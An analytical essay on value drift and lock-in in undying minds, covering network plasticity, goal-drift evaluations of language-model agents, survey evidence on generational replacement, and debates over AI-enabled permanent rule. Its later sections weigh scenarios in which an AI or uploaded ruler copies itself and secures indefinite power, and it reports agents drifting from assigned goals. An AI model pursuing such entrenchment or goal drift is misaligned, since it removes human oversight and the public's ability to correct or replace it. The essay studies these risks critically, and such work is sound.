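*Critical periods* are limited stretches of brain development when, as *Pandora's Box* explains, the nervous system is especially sensitive to the relevant experience and its connections are easier to change. A kitten that has one eye covered during its early months may never see well through that eye, while the same treatment does much less harm to an adult cat.

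Mice have a similar period for learning to enjoy company. In the usual test, a mouse spends time with other mice on one kind of bedding and alone on another, and researchers then measure which bedding it prefers. Adolescents learn to prefer the bedding they associate with company, but adults mostly don't.

Nardou and colleagues (2023), in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, gave 96-day-old adult male mice a single dose of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. Two days later, these mice learned the preference about as strongly as young ones, while mice given only salt water still behaved like adults. LSD had a similar effect. Eisenkoeck (2023), in *Psychedelics reopening windows of development in mice*, reports that MDMA and ketamine also worked, but cocaine didn't. The effect on the mice varied with how long each drug's immediate effects last in people.

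The mechanism seems to involve oxytocin, a hormone that plays a part in social bonding. According to *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment*, oxytocin normally helps young mice adjust certain connections in a brain region that processes reward, and this effect weakens with age. MDMA releases serotonin, which in turn releases oxytocin and seems to restore the brain's sensitivity to it. This happened only in mice that received the drug in the company of others.

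If this is right, neither worn-out brains nor too much knowledge of other mice explains why adult mice lose the ability, since one dose doesn't make an animal younger or erase what it has learned. A mind that lives indefinitely and had copied this timetable might therefore get the ability back.

However, a mouse learning to prefer bedding it associates with company is nothing like a person deciding who deserves help. Even among mice, the age curve that Nardou and colleagues used to define youthful and adult behaviour accounted for only 11% of the variation in results. The experiments also don't show whether the lessons learned in a reopened period would be good ones. If the trustee had taken the drug among planters in 1750, it might have learned to accept slavery.

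### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Artificial neural networks have no ageing tissue, but they can still become worse at learning, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two others, and so on for thousands of tasks, starting each task with the connections it had formed in earlier ones. It got about 89% of new pictures right on an early task but only about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a much simpler network could manage. The later tasks were no harder, so the network's earlier learning must have caused the decline.

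One cause is that some units in the network come to output only zero. In many networks, each unit adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Training adjusts a unit according to how a small change in it would affect the result. If a unit's total has become negative for every input, a small change has no effect, so training leaves the unit as it is, and it can keep outputting zero indefinitely.

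Connections can also grow too strong. Suppose a typical training step changes a connection by 0.01. That is a 1% change if its strength is 1, but only 0.1% if its strength has grown to 10, so the network takes far longer to reverse what it has learned. Units may also come to respond to the same things, leaving the network fewer distinct features to build on.

A network with silent units learns badly even when the new task is unrelated to the old ones, so the difficulty comes from damage done during training rather than from the knowledge it gained.

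These faults are easier to repair than faults in a brain. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks learning by continually replacing a small share of the least useful units with new, random ones. Farias and Jozefiak (2025), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, reset a unit when it appears from its past activity to have effectively stopped firing. Such methods work in researchers' tests, but they may not work for centuries in a mind that has to deal with people.

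A method that replaces little-used units could also remove a value that the mind seldom needs. The trustee might use only once in a hundred years what it learned about sheltering people during an epidemic, and the method could replace the units that store it before they are needed again.

### Networks that learn too easily

The opposite fault is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning something new destroys what a network learned earlier. A very small network could score how much help a petitioner deserves by adding one number, R, if the petitioner wears rags and another, D, if the petitioner is in debt. Both numbers start at zero. The trustee's teachers train the network only on people who are both ragged and in debt, with 1 as the correct score. Ordinary training raises both numbers equally until each is 0.5.

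The teachers then show the network well-dressed speculators who are in debt, and say that the right score is zero. Training lowers D to zero but leaves R unchanged, because no speculator wears rags. The next morning a ragged debtor gets 0.5, half the old score. The network has become less generous to the poor, even though the new training examples included no poor people.

| | R (rags) | D (debt) | Score for a ragged debtor | Score for a well-dressed debtor |
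|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the ragged debtors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After the speculators | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| If the teachers mix both kinds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows that the network did not have to forget. With R at 1 and D at zero it gets both cases right, and it would have found those values if its training had kept mixing old examples with the new ones, a method called replay. Researchers can also slow changes to the connections that mattered most for earlier tasks, or add new parts to the network for new tasks. All three methods protect old learning, but protecting too much of it would bring back the original problem.

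If an undying mind used replay, somebody would have to choose which old examples to keep. If the trustee rehearsed its memories of 1700 every night, including all those in which respectable people treated slaves as property, it would preserve its kindness but also its failure to see that slavery was wrong.

This kind of forgetting is a form of drift, because the earlier self would see no reason for it. People forget too, but they don't usually lose a whole way of treating some people after a month of dealing with others. To learn as people do, a humanlike AGI would need some similar protection against forgetting, and its designers would have to decide how strong to make it.

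### Language-model agents that lose sight of their instructions

Researchers have also begun to test whether AI agents keep to a goal during long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a goal in their instructions and had them trade in a simulated market. Some agents then faced competing goals. Others first had to pursue a different goal as a means to the assigned one, and the researchers checked whether they returned to the assigned goal. The researchers measured goal drift by how far an agent's choices departed from a neutral baseline.

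All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and when something in their surroundings pushed against the goal. They differed greatly, and the best, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting. The agents seem to have drifted partly because they increasingly copied patterns in the text before them as that text grew longer. For example, an agent that had made a hundred trades for profit would be likely to make the next one for profit too.

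That bears a fairly shallow resemblance to the trustee that guarded the charity's money until guarding it became the goal. While such an agent works, its connections normally stay fixed and only the text it is reading changes, so deleting the text returns the agent to exactly how it was. A century of hoarding has altered the trustee's mind itself, so taking away what it has been reading wouldn't undo the change.

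Like the coding agents that abandoned their instructions, these agents may have kept the same values. They also have no inborn drives that keep rewarding some ways of acting. If they learned mostly by imitation, a long record of their own behaviour may affect them more than it would affect a mind that learned from reward.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) builds on the earlier study's code and concerns how pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals. It cites Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business and even capable ones can fail disastrously in runs of more than 20 million tokens. But an agent can ruin a business without its goal changing, for example by losing track of its stock. The models in these 2025 studies are also already old, so the figures are weak evidence of how long today's agents keep to their instructions.

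A more informative experiment would let an agent learn from reward over years of experience, and periodically run saved earlier copies of it to ask whether they endorsed the changes. It would also vary the agent's work and the company it keeps separately from its age. Nobody can run this experiment on a person, but it wouldn't require a finished humanlike AGI.

### Choosing how fast a mind learns

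A programmer usually sets an artificial network's learning rate, and could keep it steady forever, lower it each year, or raise it whenever the world seemed to be changing. So even if experience does make humans stiffen, an undying mind with human drives need not follow the human pattern of impressionable teenagers and settled forty-year-olds.

Adjusting the learning rate has limits. A silent unit learns nothing at any learning rate, and the trustee's job would reward firmness however quickly the trustee learned. Nobody yet knows how to set a separate learning rate for honesty, so a designer who slowed all the trustee's learning to protect its honesty would also make it slow to understand electricity.

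Whoever can change the learning rate also has a good deal of power over the mind's values, because they can choose when, and around whom, it is most impressionable. Suppose the planters persuade an engineer to raise the trustee's rate to 30% during a two-week visit to their estates. Under the simple rule for learning from reward, ten pleasant experiences there would close 97% of the gap between the trustee's old attitude and the one the planters want. If the engineer then lowered the rate to 0.1%, it would take nearly 700 opposite experiences to undo half of the change.

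## How much social change depends on generations being replaced

Because generations replace one another, a society's values can change even if none of its members change theirs. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, calls death a natural brake on the persistence of any set of values. Without death, social change would depend much more on people changing their minds. Surveys that began in the 1970s give a rough idea of how much difference this would make.

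### Splitting a change in opinion

A hypothetical population is polled twice about a reform, some decades apart. At the first poll, everyone belongs to cohort A or cohort B. By the second, most of A and some of B have died, and a younger cohort, C, has grown up.

| Cohort | Share of the public at first | Support at first | Share of the public later | Support later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
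| B | 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| C | – | – | 40% | 80% |
| Whole public | 100% | 38% | 100% | 65% |

Support has risen by 27 points, although A and B have each moved by only 10. To see what would have happened without deaths or births, keep A and B at their original sizes and let them change their minds just as they did:

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 60% = 48%

Without replacement, support rises by only 10 points instead of 27, and the reform still lacks a majority. Of the people who died, 37.5% would by now have supported the reform, compared with 80% of the newcomers who replaced them. Because the newcomers make up 40% of the public, this 42.5-point difference accounts for the other 17 points.

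The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the calculation replaces people first, using the original opinions of A and B, and then lets the survivors change their minds, it attributes 21 points to replacement and 6 to changes of mind, because the dead never change theirs. This order understates how far an undying public would have moved.

A society could also end death without ending births. If the 40 members of C join a public of 100 and nobody leaves, 80 of the 140 people support the reform, or about 57%. That preserves 19 of the 27 points. But if later cohorts are no larger than C, each joins a larger population of older people and moves the average less than the one before.

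### Half a century of American surveys

The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh devised a version of this split for surveys that question different people each time. It fits two slopes to the answers. The first is how much support changes per calendar year among people born at the same time. Multiplying it by the length of the period gives the change within cohorts. The second is how much support changes with each later year of birth. Multiplying it by the change in the public's average year of birth gives the contribution of replacement. If nobody died or was born, that average would not change and the contribution would be zero.

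Generational replacement and people changing their minds both helped reduce prejudice against black Americans (Firebaugh and Davis, *Trends in Antiblack Prejudice, 1972–1984*, 1988). Support for same-sex marriage rose much faster, from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016 (Rosenfeld, *Moving a Mountain*). Baunach (2012) attributed only about a third of the change up to 2010 to replacement. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), a study of 13,483 adults, likewise found that the rise came mainly from changes affecting people of all ages.

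*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applied Firebaugh's method to a question that pollsters had asked for longer. The share of Americans who called sex between two adults of the same sex "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. The table gives the contributions in percentage points. The rows don't add up exactly because the study fitted each period separately.

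| Period | Change within cohorts | Replacement of cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

Over the whole period, changes within cohorts account for 58% of the rise and replacement for 37%, with a small remainder that a linear model doesn't capture. If the adults of 1973 had never died and no new adults had joined them, the estimates imply that about 39% would have given the tolerant answer in 2018, more than triple the 1973 share but still a minority.

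That figure assumes that the views of people born in 1890 would have changed as fast as those of people born in 1980. Polls on same-sex marriage suggest that older people's views changed somewhat less. According to The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*, support rose from 17% to 31% between 2003 and 2013 among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, and from 51% to 70% among those born after 1980.

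The split also depends on how researchers count answers and which population characteristics they adjust for. The main analysis counted both "always wrong" and "sometimes wrong" as disapproval, so it missed people who moved from one to the other. When Kranjac and Wagmiller used all four answers, the share due to replacement rose from 37% to about 45%. When they instead adjusted for changes in education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics of the population, the estimated contribution of replacement fell by 46%. Newcomers were apparently more tolerant than their elders partly because they differed in these characteristics. A public that never died could acquire some of them, such as education, without newcomers. But political views are so close to the attitude being explained that adjusting for them may remove some of the effect the study was measuring.

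A cohort's average tolerance can rise without anyone in it changing their mind, if its least tolerant members tend to die first. The method also cannot show whether ageing or more conservative times made cohorts less tolerant between 1973 and 1991.

Replacement explains even less of the recent change in white Americans' racial attitudes. Morgan (2022), in *Prejudice, Bigotry, and Support for Compensatory Interventions to Address Black–White Inequalities*, used surveys from 2006 to 2012 to predict how these attitudes would change if only the make-up of the population did. They changed much more than predicted. Between 2012 and 2018, a measure of racial resentment fell by 0.33 standard deviations. Morgan estimates that replacement accounts for only about a tenth of that fall, about a fifth of the change in prejudice, and about a twentieth of the change in opposition to policies that would compensate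 for racial inequality. Morgan thinks the likely cause is a revived movement for racial justice.

Generational replacement therefore matters most when few people are changing their minds. The sociologist James Davis called the differences between cohorts a society's "climate" and the changes within them its "weather", and *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau* applied this distinction to 42 survey questions. Between 1973 and 1991, cohorts tended to become less tolerant of same-sex relationships, but newer cohorts were more tolerant than the ones they replaced. Had nobody died or come of age in those years, tolerance would probably have fallen from its already low level.

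### Why replacement matters more on some issues

Generational replacement can change average opinion only if newcomers hold different views from the people they replace. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* finds minimal differences between American generations but larger ones between survey years. Support for legal abortion fell during the Reagan presidency, recovered in the 1990s, fell sharply in the early 2000s and has drifted upwards since. A public whose members never died might have gone through much the same changes.

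Successive generations can also hold similar views for decades before newcomers start to differ. Downey's *You Would Choose Now* shows that opposition to affirmative action was almost the same among Americans born in the 1940s, 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, then declined steeply among those born later. So for several decades, replacement barely reduced this opposition. *Less is More* similarly concludes that younger whites are not meaningfully changing the overall level of racial resentment.

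Generational replacement is slow. If people spend about 60 years as adults, roughly one adult in 60 dies each year and is replaced by someone reaching adulthood. Over four years, this replaces less than 7% of adults. Tolerance of same-sex relationships rose nine points, from 49.3% in 2014 to 58.3% in 2018. Sampling error aside, replacement couldn't have produced a rise that large even if every new adult had been tolerant and nobody who died had been.

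In *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, Hout (2022) compared the two kinds of change for 283 survey variables between 1972 and 2018. He measured how much a person's time of birth helps predict their answer once the survey year is known, and how much the survey year helps once the time of birth is known. Both measures run from zero (no help) to one (perfect prediction). The table shows some of the results.

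| Subject of the question | Differences between cohorts | Change within cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties for an atheist | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Men as breadwinners | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Same-sex marriage | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Confidence in Congress | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Differences between cohorts were the larger of the two for 195 of the variables, or 69%. This probably exaggerates how many values depend on replacement, because the variables include behaviour as well as opinions. Whether someone was retired changed more than any other variable. It also differed greatly between cohorts, but mainly because people born earlier were older when they took part.

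Still, the pattern in the table makes sense. Congress does something new every year, and people of all ages can react to it. Few events give a 60-year-old a reason to reconsider whether an atheist should be allowed to speak in public. A society whose members never died might keep updating its opinion of its politicians while its views on who deserves basic liberties changed very little.

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, tested another explanation. They analysed 56 poll questions asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020, and had 802 people rate how hard each one would be for most people in their country to discuss. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide were among the hardest in most countries.

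For each question, the researchers first predicted people's answers from their birth cohort alone, as if no cohort ever changed. They then fitted a second model that let each cohort follow its own trend. The ratio of the variation explained by the first model to that explained by the second is close to 1 if cohorts hardly changed, and close to zero if nearly all the change happened within them. The ratio tended to be higher for questions that were harder to discuss. A question one standard deviation harder to discuss than another had a predicted ratio about 0.15 higher, which the researchers describe as a modest effect.

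They offer two explanations. Views on sensitive subjects may be too central to how people see the world to be revised. Or people may seldom talk about these subjects, and so never find out that others disagree. The second explanation is more hopeful for a society without deaths, because people can start talking. That may have happened with same-sex relationships. Kranjac and Wagmiller report that the share of Americans with openly gay friends, relatives or colleagues rose dramatically, and that the public debate shifted from religion towards civil rights, though they don't claim to have shown that either changed attitudes.

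On that subject the two studies seem to disagree. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey found a ratio of about 0.67 in the United States and conclude that across countries the change came mostly from differences between cohorts, while Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute most of the American change to shifts within cohorts. The ratio can't be read as the share of the rise that replacement produced, because the model behind it ignores the survey year. The youngest cohorts appear only in recent surveys, by which time people of every age had become more tolerant, so the model counts some of this general shift as a difference between cohorts. Kranjac and Wagmiller's split is closer to what is needed to estimate how much an undying public would have changed.

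### What the old may have learned from the young

The worked case assumed that an undying public would still have made every change of mind seen in cohorts A and B. But some of those people may have changed because of C. A grandmother who starts to support the reform after arguing with her grandson counts as a change within her own cohort, although she might never have changed without him. If half of the movement in A and B came from contact with C, their support would have reached only 25% and 55% without C. Overall support would have been 43%, so just 5 of the 27 points would remain.

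Nobody knows how much social change depends on generations being replaced. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2021) says that scholars know a great deal about who supports same-sex marriage but have little evidence about what changed people's views. In a March 2013 poll described by The Society Pages, about a third of those who had changed their minds said they did so because they knew somebody gay. About a quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought about it more. The gay acquaintance might have been a grandchild, but might equally have been a colleague of the same age who had come out.

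The timing gives some reason to suspect that younger people helped change their elders' views. Before 1991, new cohorts were already more tolerant than their elders, while existing cohorts were becoming less tolerant. By the time older people began to change, they lived among a growing number of younger people who disagreed with them. The eventual change within cohorts, which looks encouraging for an undying society, might well have started much later if the same adults had been talking only to each other since 1973.

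Older people can change without being replaced. Danigelis (2007) found significant change within cohorts even among Americans aged 60 and over. *Ten-year panel data confirm generation gap but climate beliefs increase* reports annual surveys of the same people from 2009 to 2018. Younger people were more likely to believe that climate change is real and that humans cause it, but belief rose at similar rates at all ages. New evidence reaching everyone at once would explain this without the young having to persuade the old. However, the surveys measured these beliefs about facts, not values.

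The old also influence the young. In the worked case, C grew up while A was dying out. If all of A had stayed alive and kept running schools, churches and newspapers, fewer than 80% of C might have ended up favourable. The figure of 57% for a public with births but no deaths could therefore be too high as well.

### Planck and the deaths of scientists

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth usually wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it, not because the opponents are persuaded. MacAskill suggests that moral progress might work the same way. Scientific change is easier to study than moral change because scientists publish their opinions and historians can often tell who changed sides.

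Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978), in *Planck's Principle*, examined how British scientists received Darwin's theory of evolution in the decade after he published it in 1859. If Planck was right, acceptance should have divided by age, with the old refusing. Those who rejected the theory were older on average, but age explained only a small part of who accepted it. The geologist Charles Lyell resisted the idea for years, then publicly accepted it at about 70.

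This counts against the claim that old scientists can't change their minds. But scientists can also delay a new idea by remaining in charge. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to life-science fields when one of their most eminent researchers died early, comparing them with similar fields whose leading figure was still alive.

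After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the field, while other scientists published more. Many of these other scientists were new to the field, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still active. They were also less likely to enter a field where the remaining scientists were hostile to outside ideas. The researchers conclude that star scientists tend to keep control of their fields a bit too long.

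The two studies are consistent if a death matters mainly because it frees a position. In that case, a hundred ordinary scientists who never die might do little harm, since most would eventually accept a good theory, but one who stays at the head of a field could discourage outsiders for centuries without intending to. The trustee could have a similar effect. It may be willing to hear an argument against slavery in 1760, but a clerk who hopes for promotion may decide not to make one.

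Citations don't show that the newcomers were right. A respected leader's opinion could delay changes in values for even longer than changes in science, because people who disagree about values don't have experiments to help settle their disputes.

### When rulers die

The same reasoning applies more strongly to rulers, who can imprison their critics. *The Totalitarian Threat* (Caplan, 2008) argues that succession was an important source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. Stalin died in 1953, and three years later his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced Stalin's crimes to a party congress. Mao died in 1976, and within a few years Deng Xiaoping was dismantling collective farming and opening China to foreign trade.

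These changes didn't depend on a new generation with new values. Khrushchev was about 15 years younger than Stalin and Deng about 11 years younger than Mao, and both had spent decades in the old ruler's party. They may have wanted reform for years without being able to say so safely. If so, a cohort survey in 1952 would have revealed little about the coming changes. Succession doesn't guarantee change, though. In North Korea, power has passed from father to son twice, and the dynasty's control over its people remains severe.

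Examples like these can't easily show how much difference a ruler makes, because rulers often fall during crises that would have changed the country anyway. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, reduced this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths is usually unrelated to the economy, so a consistent change in economic growth afterward is likely to be due to the change of leader. They found that growth did change, most strongly where leaders had few constraints on their power, but they found no clear effect in democracies.

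Economic growth could rise or fall after an autocrat died, depending on who had died and who came next. This is evidence that autocrats' personal choices matter, but not that new rulers are better than old ones. The study's measure, growth, is also only loosely connected to a ruler's values, since a new leader can raise it while keeping every political prisoner in jail.

Forethought cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future, that ending ageing would add about four years to the average dictator's rule. The figure is presumably so low because most dictators lose power in some other way, such as a coup, before they would die of old age.

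An average increase of four years can be spread very unevenly. Suppose nine of ten dictators fall to coups or revolts after eight years, whether or not they age. The tenth is secure and would die of old age after 30 years in power, but without ageing he rules for 70. The average rule rises from 10.2 years to 14.2, entirely because of the tenth dictator.

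## What follows for society when nobody is replaced

In that example, even the secure dictator lost power after 70 years. A digital ruler that kept copies of itself in several countries might never lose it. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove the limit that death has put on how long values persist. Whether it did would depend partly on how stable an undying ruler's values were and partly on whether the ruler could hold off its rivals.

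### What counts as value lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, writing for Forethought, define global value lock-in as a situation in which powerful actors will very probably all keep to a much narrower range of values than the many that were possible earlier. Lock-in can eventually end, but the three writers are mainly interested in cases that last at least millions of years.

The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as making key aspects of a civilisation's future almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his colleagues avoid this definition because how hard a change is depends on who might make it. Suppose the trustee came to rule the world while it still accepted slavery. It could easily free every slave with one order, but if it was never going to want to, slavery would still be locked in.

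They admit that their definition ignores an important difference between a government that rashly fixed its first guess about how people should live and a society that had debated the question for centuries and was now unlikely to change its mind, though still willing to listen. Both would count as lock-in, but only the government would have lost its capacity to respond to good reasons. Lock-in isn't bad by definition, since a permanent refusal to keep slaves would also count.

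### Why death has mattered

MacAskill explains for Forethought that people who wanted to control the distant future have always faced three obstacles: they die, they can't choose exactly what the next generation will value, and they can't build institutions that reliably pursue their goals without them. If technology removed these obstacles, the constant change in history so far would be weak evidence that change will continue, just as a roulette ball's unpredictable movement is weak evidence that it will never settle in a slot.

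MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s or trained an AGI that closely imitated his personality. He could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely unless outsiders interfered.

Stalin may have been a poor choice of mind to copy, though. Finnveden and his colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Every copy of Stalin would want to be in charge, and would have reason to fear the others because it would remember what Stalin did to his rivals. Copies of a selfless believer in some doctrine would probably cooperate better, at least until their separate experiences led them to interpret the doctrine differently.

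A regime could last without anybody living forever if it could choose its successors' values. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose preferences their makers can choose, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A ruler could then create subjects who approved of the regime. If the ruler knew that they would never rebel, the regime could last without the spying and secret hatred that people usually imagine in a lasting dictatorship.

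The same thing could happen without a dictator. Suppose parents in 1700 had been able to make their moral opinions permanent in their children, and most had done so because they wanted their children to be good. People would still have died, but their children would have kept their views.

### Stable values and secure power

An undying ruler can lock in its values only if those values stay within a narrow range and the ruler keeps its power, and either can happen without the other.

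| | The ruler keeps power | The ruler can lose power |
|---|---|---|
| Its values stay the same | Its values are locked in | Its values survive in its own mind, but rivals can overturn its policies |
| Its values drift | The same mind always decides, but its decisions keep changing | Both the ruler and its policies can change |

A mind whose values never change can't hold a society back for long unless its power is secure. Even if the trustee's values had stayed the same since 1700, Parliament could still have outlawed the slave trade in 1807, and the trustee would have had to lend to someone else.

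A ruler with permanent power and drifting values might abolish slavery in 1800, restore it in 2000 and lose interest in the question by 2200. The ruler's future values would remain open, so this would not be value lock-in, but it would permanently settle whose values counted. No successor who had suffered under the old regime could take over and reform it, so a cruel period would end only if the ruler's own mind happened to change.

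The ruler also might not drift for ever, because it could choose to fix its values at any time and would need to do so only once. It is most likely to do this when it feels certain of them. Suppose it feels certain in one century out of ten and unsure in the rest, and has a 20% chance of fixing its values in a century when it feels certain and a 0.1% chance in a century when it feels unsure. If it ever fixes them, there is about a 96% chance that it does so while it feels certain. But feeling certain is poor evidence of being right, as the trustee's confidence about property in 1700 shows.

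MacAskill doubts that many dictators would give up power or reflect at length on what is right, though he grants that some might. He argues that moral progress often depends on having to defend one's views to people who disagree, and a dictator need never meet any. He also thinks the people most likely to win such power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. If so, a dictator's subjects would be better off if the dictator's values drifted towards those of an ordinary person than if they stayed the same.

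### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler could stay in power for a million years without planning that far ahead. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who are very likely to keep power for 10 years. They use those years to secure their position for another 20, and those 20 to secure it for another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

How long it works depends on how the risk of losing power changes over time. The table shows the chance that a regime is still in power if its risk of falling in the first decade is 10%.

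| Years in power | If the risk stays at 10% a decade | If each period is twice as long as the last, with a 10% risk in each | If the periods double and the risk in each is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 30 | 73% | 81% | 86% |
| 70 | 48% | 73% | 83% |
| 310 | 4% | 59% | 82% |
| 10,230 | Almost zero | 35% | 81% |

If the periods grow longer but the risk in each stays the same, the regime has about an even chance of lasting a thousand years but will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk also halves with each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of never losing power. MacAskill describes each longer period as very likely secure, which fits either case. To have a real chance of never losing power, a regime has to keep reducing the risk in each period even as the periods grow longer.

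The rulers can also lock in more over time. They might at first secure only their own offices, and decide decades later which laws to make permanent. Finnveden and his colleagues note that this makes lock-in easier to start, because people who would refuse to fix their values today might agree to a little more stability. Human leaders might also want stability in order to survive. If AGI sped up both technology and politics, they could face as much change within a few years as several wars and revolutions would bring.

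An undying ruler would also have a selfish reason to plan for the next century, since they would expect to be alive for it. A king who expects to die at 70 has to care about his dynasty or his religion to plan that far ahead.

### Whether anyone would win

Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality doesn't put anybody in charge. He says a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine, and notes that until recently people thought individual bacteria, which certainly compete, were immortal. A reader's comment on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* similarly argues that if undying minds with conflicting values went on fighting, natural selection would continue among them, and the future might be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth.

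MacAskill's best reply is that values could stop changing even if no single ruler defeated the others. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, as he thinks might be true of whole star systems, immortal rulers could each keep what they held at the start. A thousand sets of values could then survive side by side, with little chance that any would change. This reply depends on defence keeping its advantage, which it has never done before. Castles and trenches protected defenders only until somebody invented a way past them. MacAskill answers that inventions may eventually run out.

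Competition could also narrow the range of values without conquest. Suppose two undying trustees have equal funds in 1700 and earn the same return. One gives more to the poor, so its fund grows by 2% a year while the other's grows by 3%. After 300 years, the less generous trustee has about 95% of the money. In a human family, a miser's grandson might have inherited the money and given it all away. Hanson accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but expects this to take much longer than it would under a central authority. He criticises MacAskill for confusing such convergence with a takeover by a single power.

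Hanson also says that a takeover has to be argued for separately. The only scenario in MacAskill's book that seemed to him remotely capable of leading to a takeover was Bostrom's, in which a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined. Hanson has long been sceptical of that scenario.

MacAskill's later essay supplies more of the argument. He thinks that AI could make growth speed up as it proceeds, so a small lead could become a decisive one. If two countries both grow by 10% a year, a country that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. But suppose each country's growth rate rises with its size x, so that

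dx/dt = 0.1x²

Countries that start at 1.1 and 1.0 will then reach 110 and 10 after nine years, and the leader will be 11 times as large as its rival.

Real growth doesn't continue like this for long, and the calculation assumes that the follower can't copy, buy or steal what the leader has learned. Hanson could reasonably object that it assumes the conclusion. In Forethought's summary, MacAskill judges the chance that an intelligence explosion will begin within ten years to be over one in three. Finnveden and his colleagues avoid much of this dispute by arguing only that lock-in would be possible. It could happen without anyone taking over by force if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up a lasting institution.

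### Who would guard the debate

MacAskill's proposed safeguard is the long reflection, a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. During that time, somebody would have to keep the peace and stop any one group from overwhelming the others. In his book, he suggests, for example, international rules to prevent any country from becoming too populous. He calls this the lock-in paradox, because people would have to lock in some institutions to avoid a more thorough lock-in of values.

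Hanson thinks that a body set up as a safeguard to limit competition between nations could easily cause the problem it is meant to prevent, because it would also be strong enough to freeze their values. He suspects that many people like the idea because they believe they already know which values are best and fear that those values would lose a fair contest.

MacAskill could reply that without such a body, the ideologies that produced the most military power might suppress all the others, which would also end the debate. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest an institution that can be changed only through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. It could prevent a coup while still letting the public vote to replace the system.

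This reply shows that a central body need not fix values, but Hanson's worry still applies in another form, because somebody has to decide which arguments count as reflection and which as dangerous agitation. In 1760, many of the trustee's friends would have called the campaign against slavery dangerous agitation. A guardian that only stopped armies from crossing borders would have fewer chances to make that mistake than one that also supervised the debate.

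### The older debate about longer lives

Writers on human life extension argued about stagnation long before people worried about undying AIs. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama raised it in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). Prospect's review of the book, *After humanity*, lists radically longer lives among the three changes that most concerned him. In a public debate with Bailey, *What are the Possibilities and the Pitfalls in Aging Research* (2003), Fukuyama called life extension a perfect example of a negative externality, meaning that it benefits the person who chooses it and harms everybody else. He argued that people form their view of the world early, so societies adapt largely as younger people replace older ones. He said that the only people still voting Communist in the former Soviet Union were over 65.

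The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised President Bush and included Fukuyama, considered the same worry in 2003. Adults normally reach their prime and then make way for their children. If the prime lasted for decades, the Council thought, a "glut of the able" would leave the young waiting behind several layers of their elders, with little reason to hurry into careers or families. Companies, armies and city councils would gain experienced leaders but might adapt more slowly, and the Council feared that a society could become rigid with age even if none of its members did.

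Ronald Bailey, a science journalist, answered that people don't have to die to lose their positions. Bill Gates started his own company instead of working his way up through IBM, and the biologist Craig Venter founded new research institutes without waiting to run the National Institutes of Health. Elections let Bill Clinton become president in his forties.

These examples are good evidence that a competitive society can get around entrenched people, but they apply less well to government. A young dissident can't start a rival government the way a young programmer can start a company to compete with IBM, and elections remove politicians without replacing the voters. Even in business, the people who founded new firms were mostly young, so new challengers would depend on people continuing to be born.

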